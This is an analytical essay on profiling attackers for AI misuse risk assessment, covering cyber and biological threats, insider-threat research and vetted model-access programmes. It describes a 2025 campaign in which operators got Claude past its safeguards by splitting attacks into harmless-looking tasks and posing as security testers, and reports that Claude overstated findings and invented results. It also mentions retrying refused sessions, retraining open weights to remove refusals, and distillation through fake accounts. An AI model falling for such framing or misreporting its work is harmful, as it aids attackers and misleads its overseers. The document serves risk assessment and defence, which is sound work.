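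The operators chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then scanned the networks, found and exploited flaws, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence officers. The operators approved the move from scanning to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of which data to take.

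Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If so, the campaign involved five to ten times as much work as its human operators did themselves. This is well short of the roughly thirtyfold difference in labour between OC3 and OC4 operations.

Two examples in Anthropic's account suggest a higher multiple for some stages. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the time was about 3 to 5 per cent. The rest of the human effort presumably went into setting up the attacks and checking the results. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up results, such as credentials that did not work.

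None of these figures shows how long people would have taken to do Claude's share of the work. An assessor could find out before release by having security professionals break into a practice network, with and without the model, and recording how many minutes they spend on each intrusion.

In the year to March 2026, most attackers used models in a more limited way, mainly to save programming time. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 69 per cent used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, but only 54 accounts used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. The median account used 16 techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues think might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years earlier. Investigators who still estimate an attacker's staff numbers from the variety of its methods will tend to guess too high.

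Some of an attacker's staff do work that a model can't. RAND includes extortion, armed break-ins and placing a recruit inside the company among the ways to steal a model. A model can write a convincing job application for the recruit, but a person has to do the job. The staff count in an attacker profile is therefore useful for assessing misuse only if it separates people who work at computers from people who can act in person, because a model can multiply the effective size of the first group many times over but hardly affects the second.

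### Time

An attacker can run out of time because they have to stop or because the opportunity disappears, for example when the victim installs a security update. Working faster helps in both cases.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports an example from Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike. Someone chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database through a website. RAND allows several days for an OC1 operation. In four days, an attacker could run 64 attempts of that length one after another, or far more if they could pay to run them in parallel.

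Agents also make persistence weaker evidence of a determined attacker than it used to be. Intel's analysts expected a vandal to get bored and a believer to keep going for years. But an agent can keep looking for flaws after the person who started it has lost interest, as long as someone pays for it.

Much of the time in a biological attack is spent waiting for cells to grow and for deliveries, which take days. A model can still save some of this time by preventing failed attempts, which may be why models sped up cell culture in the Active Site trial.

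A time limit is still useful in an AI misuse assessment, because using a model does not change the attacker's deadline, and it is easy to build into a test. But RAND's "several weeks" is based on people working at a human pace, so an assessor has to state separately how many hours people will work and how long the software may run.

### Money and what it has already bought

Money can buy many of the other resources, but a budget is a poor summary of a state attacker because states reuse their attack methods. RAND gives the example of a Chrome browser exploit that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has the exploit pays only the marginal cost of using it again.

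If acquiring a capability costs F and each use costs m, n operations cost F + nm in total, or F/n + m each. If F is RAND's $500,000 and m is an invented $2,000, a group that attacks once pays $502,000. A state that uses the exploit a hundred times before anyone discovers it pays an average of $7,000 per use. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, so a state can plausibly spread the acquisition cost over that many uses.

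How much an attacker can do with $10,000 therefore depends on what they already own. In this example, a state unit that already had the exploit could use it five times for that sum, while a newcomer could not afford it. Assessors should record what an attacker already owns as well as their budget.

AI models give ordinary customers some of the same advantage. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running a finished model costs very little. The developer pays the fixed cost, F, and the attacker pays only the marginal cost, m. A small group can therefore attack at marginal cost, which only organisations with their own arsenals could do before.

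The marginal cost of an automated attack can be very low. *Mako* (2026) describes an automated system that attacked 104 practice websites for $478.99 at list prices, or about $4.61 for each one it solved. At that rate, an OC1 budget of $1,000 would cover more than 200 targets. However, practice websites contain a flaw to find, which real websites might not. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents by cost, leaves servers, storage and human analysts' time out of its dollar totals. A real attacker would also have to pay for some of these.

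*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that an attack with a low success rate can still be profitable if the attacker can try it on a massive scale. If an attempt cost $5 and one in a thousand worked, each success would cost $5,000 on average, and a single ransom could cover that many times over. This only helps an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is, since someone who wants to disrupt one particular hospital gains nothing from attempts on other hospitals.

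Models may be reducing F as well. Johnson reports that hackers increasingly build new malware for each attack, which makes the hackers harder for analysts to recognise by their tools. Hackers had more reason to reuse a program when writing one was expensive.

Budget only partly passes the three tests. It means the same thing in an AI misuse assessment as in ordinary security work, a model does not increase it, and an assessor can at least choose plausible figures for it before release. But what a given budget buys changes with every new model, and by different amounts for different tasks. Working code has become much cheaper, while laboratory equipment costs about the same as before.

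### Premises, equipment and materials

Attackers still face resource constraints, even in cyberattacks. Johnson writes that they face "no meaningful financial or resource constraints" when they choose targets, now that AI tools are cheap, but some of the methods on RAND's list involve planting a device, intercepting signals from nearby or tampering with a supplier's products. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer, but somebody has to plug it in first.

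RAND's "infrastructure" covers very different resources, from security tools that anyone can download to hidden access to foreign networks that a state has built up over decades. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign relied overwhelmingly on free, standard security tools and wrote software to connect them to Claude. An OC5 operation may also use the hidden access, which an attacker can't get through a subscription.

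For chemical and biological weapons, the physical requirements are stricter still. A model can suggest a supplier or a substitute ingredient, but someone has to buy the materials, take delivery and find somewhere to work unnoticed. The uplift trials provide little evidence about these steps, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and nobody carried out the plans that Gupta and colleagues collected. Active Site's results apply only to novices who already have a laboratory. Even a laboratory is not enough, since the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo was rich and still largely failed with these weapons.

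Equipment and materials carry over to AI misuse assessment better than any other countable resource, because they mean the same whether or not the attacker uses a model, and the model does not supply them. An assessor can also study prices, licences and suppliers' checks before the model is finished. For chemical and biological weapons, equipment and materials belong in the profile itself rather than among the multipliers, where Sandia's matrix puts them.

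### Computing power and access to a model

An attacker who relies on a model needs computing power and access to the model, which the older taxonomies do not list as resources. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out intrusions together, defines an attacker's budget as limits on tokens (the fragments of words that models process), elapsed time and the risk of detection. These limits give a short profile of an automated attacker, and an evaluator can mostly control them.

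Evaluators set a computing budget whether or not they think of it as part of an attacker profile. *Beyond Success Rate* capped the cost of each run and counted any run that exceeded the cap as a failure. Most of the models that succeeded finished well below the cap, so it probably had little effect on the results, but a cap could decide the outcome of a harder task. A model that needs $500 to break into a network will fail a test with a $50 cap, and the developer might conclude that the model lacks the ability.

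Attackers can get access to a model by opening an account, buying from an illegal reseller, stealing the model or downloading one whose developer has published the weights. A developer can cut off account holders, and Anthropic banned the espionage group's accounts as it identified them over ten days, but nobody can do that to a group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. A thief who has stolen the weights needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture to run the model, and RAND thinks the thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

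Weaker models are good enough for many attackers. Loui told a conference in November 2026 that attackers were using older models with safeguards that are easy to overcome, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. If a model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and try again. In a June newsletter for Lawfare, Uren (2026) argued that open-weight models had closed the gap with the strongest ones, so withholding the strongest no longer kept dangerous capabilities from attackers. But if a gap of even a few months remains, restricting access gives defenders those months to fix flaws.

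Model access is an unusual resource because the developer assessing the risk partly controls it. The developer sets prices and usage limits, decides whose identity to check, and trains the safeguards. To estimate before release how much access an attacker will have, it has to predict how well these measures will work and what other companies will offer. If it publishes the weights, the only remaining limit on access is computing power, which is much easier to estimate.

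### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Cheaper labour and faster work could lead to more attackers, more attacks per attacker, better attacks or larger ones. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate these effects separately. The study, led by the organisation SaferAI, models the expected annual loss from a type of attack as the product of four factors:

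*annual loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success*

Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and assumed that the attacker has to succeed at all of them, so the attack's probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. They labelled the attackers with RAND's levels, so an "OC3 actor" can run operations up to OC3.

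For each scenario, they first estimated the loss when attackers get no real benefit from AI. They then estimated it for attackers with unrestricted use of the best models of October 2025, and for attackers with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in two sets of hacking tests.

| Scenario | Main method | Annual loss with 2025 models | Chance of success per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 phishing | Deceptive messages | Higher (largest rise) | Higher |
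| OC2 data breach | Purchased passwords, theft, extortion | Higher | No improvement |
| OC2 sale of access | Phishing, password-stealing software | Higher | Higher |
| OC3 denial of service | Floods of traffic | Higher | Higher |
| OC3 ransomware, small companies | Flaws in internet-facing software | Higher | Higher |
| OC3 ransomware, large companies | Flaws in internet-facing software | Lower | Higher |
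| OC4 sabotage, small facilities | From office network to control systems | Higher | Higher |
| OC4 sabotage, large facilities | From office network to control systems | Higher | Higher |
| OC5 espionage | Malware that changes its form, data theft | Lower | No improvement |

Seven of the nine scenarios showed uplift, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more. Murray and colleagues also calculated *volume uplift*, the change in the total number of attacks (actors multiplied by attempts). It was largest for OC1 phishing and OC2 data breaches. In the data breach scenario, losses rose even though attacks were no more likely to succeed.

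The study compared the factors' logarithms to see which mattered most, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Suppose AI doubled the number of actors and made success 1.5 times as likely, which would triple the loss. The number of actors would account for 63 per cent of the increase and success for 37 per cent. No single factor was consistently the largest across the nine scenarios, but attempts per actor was never the largest. The estimates assumed that an attacker who attacked more often would run a greater risk of detection by the police and would lack the infrastructure for many more attacks. If that is right, cheaper labour would mostly leave attackers limited by another shortage, such as a lack of infrastructure.

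The study found no clear sign that AI would let ransomware gangs move from small companies to large ones. The results for infrastructure were mixed, with more attackers trying large facilities but a smaller rise in successful attacks there than at small ones.

### How much the estimates can bear

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures to make decisions, partly because of where the estimates came from. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. The nine worked only on ransomware against small companies, and that scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

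To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Such differences can become very large when the estimates are multiplied together. In some cases, the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates was more than ten times that calculated from the simulated experts' estimates.

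The lower figures for OC5 espionage are especially doubtful. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of 2025 might mislead a highly capable team and slow it down, and they lowered all four factors. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can reduce the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. For quantities, the study calculates the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the baseline number of attacks runs from 1 to 100 and is most likely 10, the mean is 23.5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, the mean falls by more than half, to 10.8.

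Data are also scarce, because attackers do not publish their failures and victims often do not disclose attacks. The hacking tests don't cover deceiving people, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, yet the largest uplift was for phishing. They chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a real difference, so "seven of nine" is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. The study is more useful for showing where experts disagree, which is also what Murray and colleagues hope it will do.

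The 2025 espionage campaign partly tests the OC5 result. A state-sponsored group used AI against about 30 targets and met the predicted friction, because Claude made false claims that the group had to check. The group evidently still found AI worth using. However, its mostly standard tools suggest that the campaign was below OC5.

### More attacks of familiar kinds

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) says attackers were using AI agent frameworks that developers had designed for authorised security tests. The weaknesses they exploited were not new. Johnson quotes the NCSC's explanation that the change was in "how quickly and persistently" attackers could work, at low cost, with open models or illegally resold access.

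*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that the agents' tools give a typical attacker "no new capability", but also that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability". These statements can both be true because the individual tools were already available, but an agent can use them faster, search more thoroughly and run cheaply on many targets at once. An assessor who asked only whether a model enables new kinds of attack, or who looked only at the attacker's level, would have missed this uplift.

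The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent framework, which also makes it harder to infer an attacker's resources from their tools. For now, the frameworks are easy to detect because they produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Victims may therefore notice and report these attacks more often than quieter ones, so the number of reports could have risen faster than the number of attacks.

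The NCSC had earlier judged it almost certain that by 2027 AI tools would increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. But as late as 22 September 2026, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Anyone who relied on incident data that summer would have concluded that cheaper attacks made little difference.

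The finding that the attacks were not novel may not last either. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaws. The November finding concerned what attackers did with cheap models. How soon they can do what the best models can depends largely on their access to models and computing power.

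Defenders can run short of staff too. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that some firms lack the capacity to deal with the rise in attacks and blame AI, though others in the industry disagree. During a shortage, the same attack can do more damage because nobody is free to respond. An attacker profile describes only the attacker, so an assessor who wants to estimate harm has to account for defender staffing separately.

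## Access and position: what insider-threat research adds

An insider can do serious harm with almost none of the resources used to rank attackers. Someone who works in a laboratory and wants to steal from it already has a key, knows which freezer to open and has a reason to be in the room at night, whereas an outsider would have to get past the guards and find the right freezer. The employer has already paid for the insider's equipment and training, much as a state has already paid for the exploits it reuses. Budget and headcount are therefore poor guides to what an insider can do, and insiders fit poorly in RAND's OC3 level, which groups them with crime syndicates.

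Insiders also know things that outsiders can't easily find out. The Department of Homeland Security's *National Risk Estimate* (2013), a study of insider threats to US infrastructure, notes that malicious insiders know where an organisation is vulnerable and may have created the weaknesses they mean to exploit.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

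The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, sent the 2001 anthrax letters and acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested the case. The Department of Justice set out its argument in February 2010, and much of it concerned a flask of spores labelled RMR-1029, which Ivins looked after. It held spores pooled from more than thirty production runs, some of them at another army site. Investigators also pointed to the long hours Ivins spent alone in the laboratory at night before the mailings, which he could not explain to their satisfaction.

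If the FBI is right, one scientist at Fort Detrick carried out the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in a few weeks with very little money, so they would rank near the bottom of any scale based on people, time and money. The sect Aum Shinrikyo had far more people and money, but when it sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain and apparently injured nobody. The Fort Detrick scientist could get a virulent strain where he worked.

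The scientific evidence is weaker than the FBI's conclusion suggests. At the FBI's request, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed it and reported in February 2011. The letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax. The FBI had collected more than a thousand samples of this strain from about twenty laboratories and tested them for four genetic variants found in the letters. Eight samples had all four variants, and the FBI traced all eight to the flask. The committee agreed that this was consistent with the flask being the source, but thought the same variants might have arisen independently in another culture. It decided the science alone could not settle where the spores came from. The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty.

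The committee also found that nobody could infer the sender's skill from the spores. Preparing them might have taken two or three days or several months, depending on the method. So an assessor can't assign a firm value to skill or time, even for one of the best-studied biological attacks in history. Access is a little easier to assess. Even if the FBI named the wrong person, the sender had a strain that few laboratories held, and most likely worked in one of them, knew someone who did, or stole from one.

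### Classes based on harm to the employer

The largest collection of insider cases belongs to CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It sorts malicious insiders mainly by what they do. Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) has the definitions of the three main classes:

- *Sabotage* is the use of computers to direct specific harm at an organisation or a person, for instance by deleting data or bringing down systems.
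- *Theft of intellectual property* is the use of computers to steal things such as source code, designs or confidential customer information.
- *Fraud* is the unauthorised changing of an organisation's data for personal gain, or the theft of information that leads to a crime such as identity theft.

CERT's collection of insider cases began with a study for the US Secret Service, for which CERT examined 150 cases from 1996 to 2002. The Software Engineering Institute (2011) later counted 640 US cases: 248 of fraud, 134 of sabotage, 120 of espionage, 84 of theft of intellectual property and 54 that fitted none of these types. The collection had grown to more than 3,000 cases by the seventh edition of CERT's guide for employers (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), which added misuse of authorised access, workplace violence and unintentional incidents to the main types.

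All 3,000 cases ended with a conviction or a finding of civil or criminal liability. This makes the facts fairly reliable, but it excludes insiders who were never caught and those whose employers kept the incident quiet. CERT's statistics in Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) are narrower still. They cover only US incidents with public information, mostly from federal criminal courts, and omit cases that ended in a settlement.

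CERT's total probably omits a huge number of incidents. Gardner and colleagues cite a survey in which 60 per cent of organisations had at least 20 insider incidents a year. At that rate, a hundred organisations would have at least 1,200 incidents a year and would pass CERT's twenty-year total in two and a half years. Many of the survey incidents were presumably careless or trivial, so the two counts measure different things, but nobody can work out from convictions how often employees deliberately harm their employers.

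Court records also document some of what led up to the act better than the rest. The stressors CERT recorded most often were dismissal (375 incidents) and resignation (245), and no other appeared in more than 55. It recorded disgruntlement as a concerning behaviour in only 57 incidents. A prosecutor has to establish when someone left the company but has less need to show that they were unhappy there, so disgruntlement may have been more common than the court records show.

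The anthrax letters fit these classes badly. Two of the three main definitions involve harm to the organisation or the theft of its property by computer, and Gardner and colleagues define an insider threat as something that could negatively affect the organisation. The laboratory's reputation suffered, but the people who died had no connection with it. "Misuse of authorised access" is the nearest type. Most AI misuse also harms outsiders. CERT's classes are useful to a company worried about an employee who copies a model's weights, but much less useful for working out who might use the model to attack a city.

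### Access, authority and knowledge

The International Atomic Energy Agency advises states on securing nuclear sites, where an insider's victims may well live outside the site. Its *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) lists three attributes that give insiders an advantage. *Access* covers buildings, materials and computer systems, including remote connections. *Authority* is the right to carry out operations or give orders to other staff. *Knowledge* covers the site, its procedures and its defences.

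An insider may need only one of the three. The IAEA's example is a manager at headquarters who has little physical access to the plant but could issue a counterfeit delivery order that sends material elsewhere. The agency also counts vendors, contractors, emergency crews and government inspectors as potential insiders. A profile that lists only "employee" therefore excludes some potential insiders and omits most of the relevant detail.

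The IAEA then sorts insiders by what they are prepared to do:

- An *unwitting* insider has no wish to cause harm, but an attacker exploits them without their noticing, for example through a malicious link in an email.
- A *passive* insider knowingly gives an attacker information and does nothing else.
- An *active, non-violent* insider uses stealth or deceit to steal material, disable an alarm or open a door.
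- An *active, violent* insider is also willing to use force against staff.

The IAEA expects passive insiders and active, non-violent ones to stop if they are likely to be identified. An active, non-violent insider might risk the theft being noticed, but probably not being identified as the thief. Like Sandia's intensity score, these categories describe how much a person would risk, not what the person can do, so a passive insider may have far better access than a violent one.

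An insider who steals nuclear material slowly, in quantities too small for the plant's measurements to detect, may collect a significant amount without ever confronting a guard. An outsider could hardly do this, and the insider's advantage is hard to express as a budget or a number of staff.

The IAEA defines the categories without estimating how often each occurs. It suggests them for building test scenarios and for the *design basis threat*, the official description of the attackers that a plant's security must withstand. They suit both uses, because a plant can rehearse a violent theft without knowing how likely one is, but they can't support a forecast. They also reflect the guards' point of view. "Violent" refers to force against staff, so whoever sent the anthrax letters would probably count as non-violent, despite killing five people.

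An AI model affects the three attributes differently. It can supply general knowledge about how a type of plant works, though seldom the layout of a particular one. It can't grant authority, but it can help someone fake it, for instance by imitating a manager's way of writing. It can also help an outsider create unwitting insiders through phishing, for which the SaferAI study estimated the largest rise in losses.

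### From predisposition to hostile act

CERT's classes and the IAEA's categories describe insiders who are already acting or willing to act. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), try to describe how an ordinary employee becomes one. Their model has four elements before the act:

1. The person has *predispositions*, such as a psychiatric disorder, a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or contacts with an adversary.
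2. *Stressors* follow, which may be personal, professional or financial.
3. The person then shows *concerning behaviours*, such as security violations or arguments with colleagues.
4. The organisation responds badly, perhaps by ignoring the signs or by dismissing the person in a way that provokes revenge.

The risk is supposed to rise as these accumulate, roughly in that order, and help or good management can take someone off the path. Shaw and Sellers apply the model to Benedict Arnold, the American general who defected to the British in 1780, Chelsea Manning, who gave classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010, and Aaron Alexis, who attacked the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. All three fit, but Shaw and Sellers chose cases whose outcomes they knew, and a list this broad would also fit many people who never betrayed anyone.

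The figures behind the model have the same weakness. In one study of 24 convicted US spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. In another, 92 per cent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before they gave secrets to a foreign government. Neither figure comes with a comparison group of loyal employees. Most people who have held a job for several years have probably had a bad experience of this kind, so having had one may hardly distinguish spies from anyone else.

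The figure for alcohol could be informative, but it still wouldn't identify a spy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one employee in 100,000 is a spy and that 10 per cent of loyal employees have a drinking problem. Drinking problems would then be about eight times as common among spies (83 per cent against 10), so an employee with a drinking problem would still have only about a 1 in 12,000 chance of being a spy.

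Shaw and Sellers could fairly reply that their model relies on several factors together. If four signs were independent and each was eight times as common among spies, an employee who showed all four would have about a 1 in 20 chance of being a spy, which is high enough to justify a discreet inquiry. But drinking, debt, divorce and arguments at work often have a common cause, so the second sign adds less than the first and the fourth may add very little.

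The evidence for the order of the steps comes from an unpublished analysis of a CERT database, so CERT's cases and the critical path do not independently confirm each other. Shaw and Sellers list the order as something researchers could still test. They say that the ability to predict who will commit a harmful act is "not well established", and offer the model mainly as a way to assess people who have already come to the attention of security staff. This helps because that smaller group should contain a higher proportion of real insider threats.

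Later work has broadened the model more than it has tested it. Shaw, in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, describes new stressors that practitioners suggested, including mergers and pandemics, and calls the recent additions "useful hypotheses". A pandemic puts stress on everyone at once, so it can't by itself distinguish one employee from another. Shaw also describes a 20-minute scoring tool whose results correlate closely with those of a two-hour version. The short tool is therefore a good substitute for the long one, but both could be wrong about the same people.

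The anthrax investigation illustrates both kinds of mistake. In 2011 a panel of behavioural experts reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records and reported that the history in them would have disqualified him from a security clearance, had the army known about it. But the panel already knew whom the FBI had accused, and no manager would normally see those records. Investigators had earlier focused on Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at Fort Detrick and seemed to fit. The government later cleared Hatfill and paid him a settlement worth several million dollars. More than a hundred people had access to the flask, so even a good description of a suspicious scientist could have matched several of them.

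DHS reported the same problems across US infrastructure in 2013. It found that organisations had trouble predicting what would turn a trusted employee against them and lacked reliable, shareable data on attacks. It also said the data did little to explain why insider attacks had not risen significantly.

### Three kinds of access

In AI misuse, "access" can mean access to the target, to materials and laboratories, or to a model with fewer safeguards. An attacker can have any one of these without the others.

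| Access to | Who controls it | Can a model supply it? | Can an assessor estimate it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | The victim | Often, for computer networks; rarely, for buildings | Partly, by attacking practice networks |
| Materials and laboratories | Suppliers, employers, regulators | No, though it may suggest substitutes | Fairly well, from existing checks and rules |
| A model with fewer safeguards | The developer, unless the weights are public | No | For the developer's own model, partly; for rivals' models, poorly |

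Some attacks require more access to the target than others. Whoever sent the anthrax letters needed only a postal address, whereas a thief of nuclear material needs to get inside the plant. In cyberattacks, a model can give the attacker access by finding a flaw or writing a convincing message, so an attacker profile that lists "no access to the network" may soon be outdated. The profile should record the access the attacker starts with, and the estimate of uplift should cover any access the model adds.

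Access to materials and laboratories changes much less. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends that suppliers verify customers and screen every order of synthetic DNA or RNA longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of a genetic sequence). It also recommends a central system to detect buyers who split an order into fragments, and licences for sensitive laboratory equipment. An employee of a recognised institute would easily pass most customer checks, because they are designed to approve such people.

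One job can provide several kinds of access. Suppose one person in 1,000 works in a suitable laboratory and one in 1,000 can use a model with fewer safeguards. If the two were independent, one person in a million would have both. But if the same employers provide both, the true figure could be close to one in 1,000. An assessor who multiplies the two probabilities could therefore underestimate the number of people with this dangerous combination almost a thousandfold.

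### Approved organisations and their members

Developers have started to give some customers a less restricted model than everyone else gets. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page on a model it released in November 2026, describes Mythos as the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance on risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is open only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, who apply through two verification programmes. A profile that names only the underlying model is therefore incomplete, because two people using that model may get very different help.

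The details of the cybersecurity programme show how membership works. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three tiers.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, developing exploits | Organisations only | 75 |
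| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only | 25 |

An individual applying for the lowest tier needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For the higher tiers, Anthropic examines the organisation more closely, and it reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. The organisation must attest that it runs background checks, and an administrator then assigns access to particular users. Anthropic so relies on the employer for much of what it knows about the 75 people in a red team. Their jobs give them access to the model, and the administrator has something like the authority the IAEA describes.

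An outsider with enough money and time can sometimes gain this position. A small security firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. RAND's OC3 attacker has $1 million but only several months, so the one-year rule is a real obstacle to that attacker and a much smaller one to a state. An outsider could also steal an approved user's login. Anthropic evidently expects such attempts, since it requires phishing-resistant login methods for the two higher tiers and will require them for the lowest from 15 December.

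Biology has similar programmes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced an earlier pair of models, describes a scheme for life scientists that the company developed with the US government. The scheme lets professionals use the model for research and development while the other safeguards stay in place. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers select institutions a less restricted service after considering their biosafety and security controls.

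*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for vetting users. It says content filters are badly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do, and it proposes checks like those banks use against money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists, software would compare the model's output with known sequences, and the developer would watch for behaviour that didn't match a user's declared research.

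Such a scheme would probably exclude most of the novices in the uplift trials, which is a considerable benefit. But it would have admitted Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the anthrax case, because the army's own biodefence laboratory, where he had worked for two decades, would have vouched for him. Monitoring might not have helped either, because questions about growing and purifying anthrax spores would have matched his declared research.

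An expert with a flask of purified spores needs little advice about anthrax, so a model could have added little despite the expert's excellent access. An insider who works at an approved institution but lacks one skill is more worrying. A virologist who can't design a sequence, for example, might gain a lot from a model they can use only because their employer is approved.

Vetting may also deter people by making them identifiable. If the IAEA is right that most types of insider stop when they expect to be identified, an account tied to a named person should deter many of them. It would do little to stop an attacker who accepts prison or death. With some exceptions, Anthropic requires customers in its cybersecurity programme to let it retain data for monitoring, which makes later identification more likely.

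Anthropic is phasing in a system that would give employers more of this work. Customers will store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. An employer can combine a suspicious conversation with what colleagues have noticed, whereas Anthropic sees only the conversation. But the employer then has to respond sensibly, and poor responses by employers are the last step on Shaw and Sellers's path.

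Wider access also means more potential insiders. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, and later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic explained that general release would need much stronger safeguards than any developer then had, as far as it knew. Suppose one approved user in 10,000 would misuse the model. A hundred organisations with 75 users each would then have a 53 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and a thousand organisations of the same size would almost certainly include several. This rate is invented, and the data on insiders are too weak to provide a reliable one.

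### When anyone can download the model

Publishing a model's weights removes this third kind of access as a barrier, and users can retrain the model not to refuse requests. An insider at a vetted company then has no advantage with that model over a stranger who has enough computing power.

Vetted access can therefore withhold only what the restricted model does better than the best downloadable one. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) likewise presents the company's restricted release as a temporary opportunity for defenders. An attacker profile that lists this kind of access needs to date it, because access that gives an attacker an advantage now may give none less than a year later.

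Outsiders can shorten the window through *distillation*, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, and that someone could then release the copied capabilities without adequate safeguards. A distiller using the public version should get less of the restricted material than one with an approved account, so approved organisations are attractive targets for theft even when their members are honest.

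Once a downloadable model is good enough for the task, assessors have to distinguish attackers by the other two kinds of access. These still separate people sharply for a biological attack, since someone at home with an unrestricted model has no virulent strain or laboratory. They separate people much less for a cyberattack, because the model may be able to find its own way into the target.

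## Motivation and willingness: what terrorism research adds

Most people with access to a laboratory or a powerful AI model do not want to kill anyone. The harm a model leads to therefore depends partly on how many people do, how long they would keep trying and what they would risk. AI developers' thresholds leave out these factors. Terrorism researchers have studied them for decades, but have few cases involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

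### Ideology, aim, organisation and risk

Researchers most often sort terrorists by ideology. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, uses categories such as Islamist, ethnonationalist, left-wing, right-wing, cult and anti-abortion in the databases that Binder describes in *Foundational Datasets* (2025). Ideology is a weak predictor of how many people someone wants to kill, because most people who share an ideology never attack anyone, and those who attack have different aims.

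Some groups use violence to bargain, for instance to win independence or the release of prisoners. *Toxic Terror* (Tucker, 2000), a book of case studies on chemical and biological terrorism, argues that such groups have good reasons to avoid mass killing. They might kill their own supporters, lose public sympathy and provoke a crackdown that destroys them. Members who object might also inform the police. A sect that believes God has ordered it to start a final battle has fewer reasons to hold back.

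However, attackers who bargain for political goals can also be willing to kill large numbers of people. Osama bin Laden demanded that American forces leave what he considered Muslim holy land. He also told an interviewer that trying to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would be no crime, and that any American who paid taxes was a legitimate target.

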